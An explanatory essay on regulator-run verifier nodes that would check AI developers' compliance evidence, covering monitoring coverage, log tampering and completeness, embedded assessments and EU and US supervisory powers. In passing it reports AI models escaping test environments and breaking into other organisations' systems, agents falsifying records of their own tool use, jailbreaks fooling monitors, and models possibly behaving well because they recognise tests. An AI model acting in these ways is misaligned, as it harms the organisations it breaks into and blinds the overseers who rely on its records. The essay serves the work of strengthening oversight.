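# Regulator-run verifier nodes: direct supervisory checks on AI firms' compliance evidence

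## What a regulator's verifier node is

A regulator's verifier node is a machine or service, controlled by a supervisor or its delegate, that receives records from a regulated firm and checks them using rules the firm cannot change. In AI, the firm is a model developer and the records are its compliance evidence, meaning the logs, test results, measurements and model access that a supervisor uses to judge whether the firm followed a rule. Supervisors of online gambling, banking and nuclear material already read firms' data in comparable ways. For AI the node is still a proposal, and no AI regulator appears to run one as of December 2026. The term has no single founding text, so anyone who wants a node has to assemble it from parts others built for other purposes.

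### One claim, three ways to check it

Suppose a firm tells its supervisor that every run of its internal AI agents last week was monitored. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by writing and executing code, and a run is one complete job. Developers let agents work inside their own systems, sometimes within reach of the company's most sensitive assets, and use other models as monitors to read the agents' activity and flag problems. A monitor can catch misbehaviour only in the runs it reads, so the supervisor would want to know whether the claim is true.

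The simplest way to find out is to take the firm's report. California already relies on reports for a related question. State law requires developers of the most advanced models to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). But even an honest report can cover less than the supervisor wanted to know. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. In July 2026, models under test inside OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The monitors that read models' reasoning did not catch it because OpenAI was not running them on the cybersecurity tests involved. Charnock and colleagues conclude that high coverage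 within one category of activity can leave large gaps in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the EU AI Act, under which firms can generally meet their duty to update risk assessments with periodic reports that may not let a regulator follow what agents actually do.

A supervisor can instead demand the evidence behind the report, which is roughly how the European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models work. The supervisor then sees more than the firm's summary, but the request comes after the events and covers only the records the firm kept. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small firms, describes an extreme case. An agent assembled and then discarded 219 contacts who were not eligible for the firm's messages, and the only trace was a transcript that nobody kept. If a regulator had later asked what the agent did, the firm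 could have produced only the sent emails. Large developers keep far more, though not everything. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, sent evaluators to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts than the one they first received, and they estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing because software environments had reset or runs had ended early.

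A verifier node combines standing access with automatic checking. Under standing access, the supervisor receives records continuously or on a schedule, without a new request each time. The firm may send them (push) or the supervisor may fetch them (pull). Either way, the supervisor would already hold last week's list of runs and monitoring log when the firm made its claim, so the firm could not choose what to show after learning what the supervisor was looking for. Standing access costs both sides more and leaves the supervisor with a store of company secrets to guard.

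### Inputs, checks, output and the person who acts

Before a machine can check the claim, someone has to settle what it means. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm's sentence about its agents gives a period but little else. It leaves unclear whether a "run" includes the helper agents that an agent launches, whether test runs count, and whether a run was "monitored" if a monitor read one message in ten, three weeks later.

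METR spent three weeks in March 2026 testing the monitoring of internal agents at Anthropic. It found that the monitoring missed calls to helper agents entirely and did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A checkable version of a company's monitoring claim might therefore be that version 3 of the monitor read the whole transcript of every agent run started on the company's computers between Monday and Sunday, including helper agents and tests, within an hour of the run's end.

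Given that wording, the node needs a list of every run, the monitor's own log, and the text of the policy in force that week. The list should preferably come from the system that allocates computing time, not from the agents themselves. The checks are mostly routine matching. The node finds the log entry for each run, compares the times and the version number, and confirms that nobody has tampered with the list or the log.

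The node returns pass, fail or query, which correspond to Zhao's verdicts of supported, contradicted and undecidable. A single unmonitored run is enough for a fail, but a pass requires evidence about every run. The node returns a query when the evidence can't settle whether every run was monitored. If a storage fault destroyed the monitor's log for Tuesday night, for example, the node would find runs without monitor entries, but the monitor may well have read them. Zhao treats such a loss as undecidable and advises auditors to name the record that would have settled the question and to report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. This advice is especially important for a regulator, because otherwise a firm could turn a fail into a query by losing the relevant log.

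The output then goes to an official at the supervisor. If the output is a query, the official asks the firm for the missing record or an explanation. If it is a fail, the official hears the firm's side and decides whether to open a case. The node cannot make that decision, because its verdict covers only compliance with the stated policy. The official, and perhaps later a court, must decide whether an unmonitored test run broke the law and who is responsible for it.

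### Altered, incomplete or untrue

The evidence may include altered or false records, or some records may be missing. Evidence that rules out one of these faults often has no bearing on the others.

In the literature on verification, the prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that examines the evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, applies these terms to states that sign a treaty, where each state may have to be both prover and verifier. With a verifier node, the AI firm is the prover, and the supervisor is the verifier and uses the node to examine the firm's evidence.

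Cryptography is good at detecting changes to records. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. With a digital signature, the firm signs a record using a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. A commitment is a hash that the firm hands over now to fix the content of a record it may show later. If the firm sends the node a commitment to each day's log at midnight, it cannot rewrite Tuesday's log on Friday without detection. The node needs to hold the commitment because a firm that keeps the only copy of its hashes can rewrite the log, compute new hashes and sign everything again.

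None of this helps when a record was never made. Zhao proves this with a short argument that also applies to the monitoring claim. In one version of last week, the monitor read every run. In another, the same things happened, but there was also an unmonitored run that the firm left out of its records. A node that reads only the firm's records receives identical files in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. A pass would be wrong in the second case and a fail would be wrong in the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is a query. A node that relies solely on the firm's own logs can therefore never properly return a pass, however carefully the firm signs them.

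The remedy is a second record, kept by someone the firm does not control. In Zhao's teaching example, an agent's signed log passes verification but lists only three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. He also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. Zhao counts a gateway run by another team in the same company as independent. That may be reasonable for checking one agent and the team that runs it, but it seems too lenient for a regulator, who must verify the claims of the whole company. If the firm rents its computers from an outside cloud provider, that provider's usage records would be a better second source.

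A record can also be intact and present but false. During the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to falsify the record of their own tool use, and METR and Redwood Research found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Hashing one of those transcripts would preserve the falsehood. Attestation helps to some extent. An attestation is a signed statement, often produced by hardware, about what software ran or what a measurement showed. It could establish that version 3 of the monitor processed a given transcript, but not that the monitor was effective. METR found that basic jailbreaks, meaning text written to make a model disregard its instructions, reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors. A firm could therefore truthfully attest that it ran a monitor even if the monitor missed the behaviour it was meant to catch.

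### The Boston Fed's supervisory node

The closest precedent comes from banking. In February 2019 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, published *Beyond Theory*, a white paper on its trials of blockchain, a transaction ledger that many computers (nodes) share and extend by agreed rules. The paper describes a simulated network of three banks. To keep transactions private, each pair of banks used its own channel, a separate ledger open only to its subscribers. The team added a "supervisory node" and subscribed it to all three channels so that it could "listen" to every transaction. The supervisor would get its copy through the same channel as the banks, and no bank would have to prepare a regulatory return.

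The arrangement was awkward to scale because a hundred banks dealing in pairs would need 4,950 channels, and the supervisor would have to join each one. CoinDesk's *Boston Fed Announces Plans To Design a Blockchain 'Supervisory Node'* (2019) reports that Jim Cunha, a senior vice president at the Boston Fed, also described a future with one blockchain for securities, another for derivatives and a third for cash, and asked how a supervisor could monitor all of them.

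The idea's appeal owed a lot to the 2008 financial crisis. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who chaired the US derivatives regulator in 2019, was an executive at a trading platform for credit default swaps when the investment bank Lehman Brothers was failing. These swaps are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In *The Digital Trinity*, Giancarlo (2019) recalled a bank regulator telephoning to ask about the exposures of several major banks, because it had few other ways to learn them. Swaps written on Lehman had a face value of $400 billion, but most of them offset one another, and the net exposure was under $8 billion. He argued that a regulator with a live view of a shared ledger could have seen this and acted sooner and with better judgement. This counterfactual is generous because it assumes that every relevant trade was on the ledger and that somebody at the regulator could make sense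 of it under pressure.

Cunha argued for such nodes in the Boston Fed's *Blockchain, the future, and the end of the Wild West*, and listed worries that apply equally to AI. A supervisor might see things it has no right to see. Firms that know someone is watching might feel protected and grow careless. Faulty software in the supervisor's node might disrupt the network it observes. The white paper reported no results on the supervisory node and disclaimed any intention to use one in real supervision. Three months later Cunha told CoinDesk, "We are really starting from scratch," and said design work could begin that summer. The same year, Raphael Auer of the Bank for International Settlements developed a related idea called embedded supervision.

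The banking analogy is weaker when it comes to checking that records are complete. On a shared ledger the entry is the transfer, so a supervisor subscribed to every channel sees every payment made on it with almost no extra work. An AI firm's log only describes events that happened elsewhere, and an agent can run without leaving an entry, so the node needs another way to establish that the log is complete.

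### Which parts exist for AI

The parts that deal with alteration are the most developed. Kao (2025), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, built a prototype library that hashes and signs a fixed-size piece of evidence for each event, and measured a small, predictable overhead per event on ordinary hardware. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording joint work by people and AI agents, includes a scenario similar to a verifier node. A regulator inspects advice that a financial firm gave to fifty clients over two years, some of it from an adviser who has since left. An outside service holds an anchor for the chain of records, so the inspector can verify the chain without trusting the firm's systems. Both designs seal only the records that exist, so they would not reveal advice that nobody logged.

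Hardware for attestation exists too. Harack and colleagues note that some leading AI chips already include confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed computation on private data and see only the result. They still judge that states could not yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include secret military uses of AI. A national regulator has an easier problem because it can inspect a company's premises and fine it.

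The closest thing in practice to a node that checks whether evidence is complete and true is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR has done this at Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI, for three weeks and six days respectively. Such evaluators can discover that a list of runs leaves out a whole category of agent, which a node that only receives the list would probably miss. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting more assessments, and Charnock and colleagues want them to run continuously. However, the evaluators work for private organisations, and the companies let them in by choice.

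Nobody has written the specification that would join these parts together. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, finds that neither the technical literature nor regulatory guidance defines a standard bundle of evidence for a firm to hand to its regulator. Zhao reports that the main international and European standards for AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September 2026. A supervisor that wanted a node next year would have to draw up the format itself, including who must write each record.

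## What AI firms know that supervisors do not

A supervisor has to know what it is missing before it can draw up a format for evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over AI systems and identifies seven things that developers have and their opponents usually lack: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, compute (processing power) and infrastructure. Supervisors start out lacking the same things, though they may have their own powers to demand disclosure, while a claimant has to persuade a judge to order it. A data feed to a verifier node would provide some of what supervisors lack.

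### Seven gaps and what would close them

Logs are the evidence best suited to a continuous feed from the firm to the regulator's node. In the *New York Times* case against Microsoft and OpenAI, the parties have disputed which logs OpenAI had to keep and whether users' privacy blocks access to logs. A node that receives logs as the firm produces them would prevent the dispute over retention, but not the one over privacy.

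A feed can also deliver documentation, but readers tend to have questions that only the people who wrote it can answer. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the company had cut from the public version. A feed could have delivered those passages, but METR also needed answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied staff interviews as well as internal documents.

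Training data is harder to check. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors are suing over the use of their books to train models, and part of the dispute is whether the company can withhold material as proprietary. A firm could send the node a list of its training files with a hash of each, which would show whether a particular file was included. But a reformatted copy of the same book would have a different hash, so a thorough search would need access to the text itself.

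A model's behaviour depends on its infrastructure, meaning the tools, permissions and network around it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A supervisor who read only the instructions would also have believed that Claude had no internet access. A feed that included records from the network itself could show supervisors the actual connection.

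A data feed makes a supervisor's lack of compute a bigger problem. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. A supervisor that received the same transcripts would need enough compute to process them and a model good enough to understand them. If it rented Claude, it would be relying on Anthropic's own product to check Anthropic.

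Records cannot replace access to the model, because logs show what a model did and a supervisor often wants to know what it would do if somebody asked. Testing the public chatbot may not answer that either. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that leading companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. The supervisor would have to test that version. This seems practical when firms agree to it, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided model access and non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

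Judging a firm's evidence takes people with relevant experience. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", which a simple program could have caught. But METR also judged the survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the framing was poor, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A program would have missed these weaknesses unless someone with relevant experience had written in checks for them.

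A supervisor may not need all seven kinds of access. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind can often replace another. Someone without access to a model's internals might learn as much from user logs, query access, and enough compute to run many queries. This is promising for a node because firms guard their models' internals closely. I expect such substitutes to work better for finding out what a system does than why it does it.

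An audit of the source code of FST, a program that analyses DNA evidence, found that the program left out weakly informative parts of a sample, which made it overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have found this omission in the published method. Repeated testing might have revealed that the results were skewed, but not why.

The auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its disclosure. A New Jersey court later relied partly on the FST findings when it ordered access to the code of TrueAllele, a rival program. Most defendants had no such precedent, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings that Cen and colleagues surveyed. Cen and colleagues call the problem a "Catch-22" because a claimant must justify a request for evidence, but the justification is usually in the evidence itself.

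### Jurisdiction that depends on hidden facts

Regulators face a version of the same problem with internal deployment, where an AI system is available only inside the organisation that built it. Suppose a law covers models that a company uses "extensively" for its own work. To show that a model is covered, the regulator has to know that it exists, what it can do and how staff use it, but it can compel the company to reveal those facts only if the model is covered. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular.

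Once a model is public, supervisors normally don't have to rely on the firm alone for information about it, because users, researchers, journalists and competitors can all see the product. They can't examine a model that the firm uses only internally. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal-only model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), and outsiders learned of it because the company chose to tell them.

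Kwon and Casper found forms of this information gap in all four legal texts they compared, as they stood in January 2026. Under the EU's rules, the provider judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. California had no register of the developers its law covers. New York's register would identify the developers but not their internal systems. A proposed US federal law would let officials request code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but officials would first have to know which company to investigate.

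This circularity is less of a problem for well-known firms, since regulators already know that OpenAI and Anthropic build advanced models. A legislature could apply the duty to companies that do something visible, such as selling a powerful model, and then require them to list every internal system, including those they consider exempt. A node could compare the list with records of how the company allocates its computing time. It would need to do so regularly, because companies can retrain and recombine internal systems without launching a product. This approach would still miss a company that had built a powerful model but released nothing.

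### What METR found in Anthropic's internal report

Outsiders can rarely measure the gap between what a firm knows and what it publishes, because they see only what it publishes. An exception came in October 2026 with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers, who work at METR, read the internal version of the report and assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

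The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitors did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable them. It left out the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and the data used to train future models. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

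The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. The reason matters a great deal to a supervisor because limited capability is reassuring only until a more capable model arrives, whereas safeguards that work might also work for the next model.

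METR had reached a similar split verdict on the February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR later saw the private August report and extensive other data. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A supervisor that recorded only whether the firm's conclusion was correct would have missed most of what METR learned.

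The October review probably understates the gap. It was, by its own description, relatively lightweight, and it drew solely on the internal report. The reviewers therefore compared two accounts by Anthropic without checking either against the underlying logs. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks, but a supervisor could not depend on a firm to show such restraint.

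### When non-compliant firms drop out

Better evidence deters a firm only if the firm then loses something by breaking the rules. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can set terms under which non-compliant firms choose to stay out of the market and compliant ones choose to enter. They use mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested people who hold private information. They assume the regulator can observe what an AI service does but not how it works inside.

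A piece of evidence, Z, might be whether a model refused a dangerous request. Results vary, so each firm has an evidence distribution, P, which gives the probability of every possible result. The regulator's requirement classifies each distribution as compliant or non-compliant. To enter the market, a firm pays a fee, C, and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets the maximum price the firm may charge for its service, depending on the result. When the firm chooses, it knows its own distribution but not what the result will be.

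The menu must meet two conditions:

- **Obedience:** for every non-compliant P, no licence is worth more than C on average, so the firm cannot expect to recover its fee.
- **Feasibility:** for every compliant P, at least one licence is worth more than C on average.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu meeting both conditions exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a firm exactly on the borderline counts as non-compliant.

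A firm can pass a test by mixing models that would each fail it. Suppose a model must refuse more than 80% of requests for help with biological weapons and more than 80% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Model A refuses 100% of the biological requests and 70% of the cyber requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But a firm that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 85% of both kinds and passes.

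No menu of licences can handle this case, because under any licence the mixed service earns the average of what A and B would earn separately. If the fee is 100 and the mixed service expects to earn 101, then A or B must expect at least 101 under the same licence, so a non-compliant firm can profit by entering. If the regulator removes that licence, it also shuts out an honest firm whose single model refuses 85% of both kinds, because that firm's evidence is identical to the mixed service's.

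The difficulty disappears when the set is closed and convex. Each compliant distribution then has a scoring rule that gives it a higher average score than any non-compliant one. The regulator can shift and scale those scores into prices so that only compliant firms expect to recover the fee.

The result is a problem for regulators who prefer checklists. Each item may be enforceable alone, but a firm fails the whole list by failing any item, and the combined set of failures is usually not convex. One remedy is to enlarge the set until it is convex. In the example, the regulator would require the average of the two refusal rates to exceed 90%. This excludes every firm that fails the original rule, but it also excludes the honest firm at 85%.

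Another solution is to collect evidence in larger blocks. The problem in the example arises because each licence depends on a single answer. If the regulator judged 10,000 answers together, A would almost never exceed 80% on cyber requests, nor B on biological ones, while the honest firm would almost always pass both. The random mixture would also pass, however many answers the regulator collected. That is acceptable if the regulator cares only about what users receive, but to ban A and B outright, it needs a record of which model gave each answer. A node should therefore collect records from the system that routes requests, as well as test scores.

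All this assumes that the firm is rational, knows its own distribution and cannot tamper with the evidence. A verifier node would have to prevent that tampering. The experiments involved fairness rules and models that rely on misleading cues, so they do not show how a leading AI developer would respond. Price-capping licences would also be an unusual way to regulate AI, though Singh and colleagues note that penalties could serve the same purpose.

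### What the firm does not know either

Sometimes a firm holds evidence without knowing what is in it. Anthropic's first search for the hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic discovered in August 2026 while gathering material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, from January. A node with all the transcripts and a good enough search could have found it before the company did.

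Access to a firm's records is less useful when the records are ambiguous. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a supervisor with every transcript may see only the same good behaviour that the company saw. Somebody would have to run a new experiment to find out more.

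## What the law lets AI supervisors demand

In the EU, a supervisor can make a company open its model for that kind of experiment, but only after issuing a specific demand. American laws mostly require developers to submit reports they write themselves. Neither system gives supervisors standing access, so a permanent feed to a verifier node would probably need new legislation or the companies' consent.

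### Records first, then the model

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, directly supervises general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Office normally starts with an information request under Article 91. The Commission can ask a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) for the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether the provider complied. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted and set a deadline.

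The next step is an evaluation, in which the AI Office examines the model itself. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows this on either of two grounds:

- **Compliance:** the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the provider met its obligations.
- **Systemic risk:** the AI Office wants to investigate EU-wide dangers from the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

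Only the compliance ground depends on an earlier information request. A node could help establish that ground. If the node returned a query about a company's monitoring and the company could not supply the missing record, the AI Office would have a documented reason to call the information insufficient. On either ground, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before evaluating a model. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards before requesting access.

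A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling would be €600 million. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that refusing an information request is itself punishable, so the Commission would not have to prove that the company's model was unsafe. In practice a fine may take longer. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and can fine a company that ignores the second.

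### Access as deep as an employee's

Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording leaves a lot of room for argument about how deep the access goes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles much of that question. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

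Under Article 2 of the regulation, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before each answer) and throughput (how many requests the connection can handle). Without these standards, a provider could comply with a connection so slow that an evaluator with 100,000 test questions got through only a few hundred.

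The access itself may include any of the following:

- queries through an API
- internal access
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction.

The last item could help with models that behave well because they have recognised a test. An evaluator might look for internal signs of that recognition, suppress them and see whether the behaviour changes, which can't be done through an ordinary chatbot.

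The regulation also lets the Commission ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and for more if the evaluation requires it. An evaluator with an employee's permissions might therefore be able to test the "helpful-only" versions that leading companies use internally. A provider could object that such a version is a different model from the one under evaluation, or that the evaluation doesn't require it. Either side could appeal to the rule that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

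Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. Developers normally limit how many requests a customer can send, block dangerous questions and suspend accounts that keep asking them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask thousands of such questions, and would look like an abusive customer. The provider would have to lift any of these restrictions that impeded the evaluation, though an evaluator testing the filters that block dangerous questions would need them left on.

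The Commission's most unusual power is that it may require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions in its logs might train its model to pass them, or work out what the Commission suspected. But without logs, the provider would have no record of its own to check if somebody later accused the evaluators of copying the weights, or if it disputed a test result. An evaluator that uses this power should keep a sealed log itself, preferably with a copy somewhere neither side controls.

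The Commission could use these powers to check much of a company's claim that it monitored every agent run last week. The list of runs and the monitor's log are records, so the Commission could request them under Article 91. An evaluation under Article 92 might then show whether the monitor could be fooled, provided the monitor or the model behind it fell within the evaluation's scope.

The Commission can't easily get the same records every week from every provider. Neither Article 92 nor Article 2 of the regulation sets a maximum length for an evaluation, so a long one could come close to standing access for a particular model and question. But each request must state its purpose and reasons. A wish to keep checking indefinitely seems a weak reason, because under the law an evaluation is a response to insufficient information or systemic risk.

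### Requests so far, but no known evaluation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. They were headed "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, considers misleading (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

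*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests from the European Commission. Many of these requests seem to have concerned copyright. Euractiv found that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, while its safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some providers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

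The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. As publicly described, these questions are mostly about a company's practices, and a company could answer many of them accurately without handing over any logs. The Commission's first use of its powers therefore produced something closer to a company's own report than to the evidence behind it.

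The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October it had demanded information from both companies (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

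According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the scientific panel contributed questions about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

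A company can answer a request for "every instance" only with the instances it has found. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four instances, so an honest answer based on that search would have been incomplete. The Commission could have discovered this only by searching the transcripts itself or having someone else do so.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), so it had not begun an Article 92 evaluation of either company. There is no public sign of one elsewhere. Formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or slip to January.

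Article 5 of the regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers, including model evaluations, before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law. A staff shortage may be one reason for its caution. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

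Uuk reports that Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have written to EU leaders. They argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing use and evaluation results. A verifier node would serve a similar purpose, though they do not specify a method.

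The AI Office is considering longer access and plans an online workshop on embedded assessments in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether such access should be continuous, fixed-term or periodic, and whether it should extend to internal-only models, internal deployment logs and monitoring systems. Continuous access of this kind would come closer to a verifier node than anything the Commission has done so far, but the Commission has not announced any plan to make providers accept it.

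### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The companies may have a good argument that the Commission had no right to ask about the incidents. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides.

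Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Its rules can start to apply when a company puts an AI system into service, but he considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escaped from a test was put into service. He thinks the law's drafters never imagined such escapes.

An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face, which has EU customers, as an example. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Stanciuc reports that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, so the Commission's case may not depend entirely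 on the escape.

Scannell's reading fits the wording more naturally. An escape still happened during a test, and the ordinary meaning of "putting into service" doesn't cover a system that leaves without its owner's permission. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. The exclusion also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but this does little to help the Commission because it was meant for deliberate field trials, not a test that the company believed it had isolated.

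It was already unclear where research ends. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned that academics who publish their models or code on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face could become liable under the Act, despite its commitment not to interfere with science. In that case, publication takes the work outside the laboratory, and the Commission now argues that an escape can do the same.

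The dispute matters for a node because some of the most useful records come from tests. If Scannell is right, the Commission could not demand a continuous feed from test environments without a change in the law. Under the Commission's own reading, its power begins when an escape affects the EU market, so it would have to learn about the escape before it could demand the records that would reveal it. A node meant to catch escapes early would need a legal basis that covers testing from the start.

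### Reports in California, New York and Illinois

American states have relied on regular reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined by the computing power used to train them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk described earlier. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

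These summaries arrive regularly, as evidence would under standing access, but the developer does the assessment, writes the summary and can propose a different schedule. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the right to obtain the test results or logs behind a summary. Under a separate provision, developers that redact their published safety documents to protect secrets must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the attorney general could ask for it in a later case.

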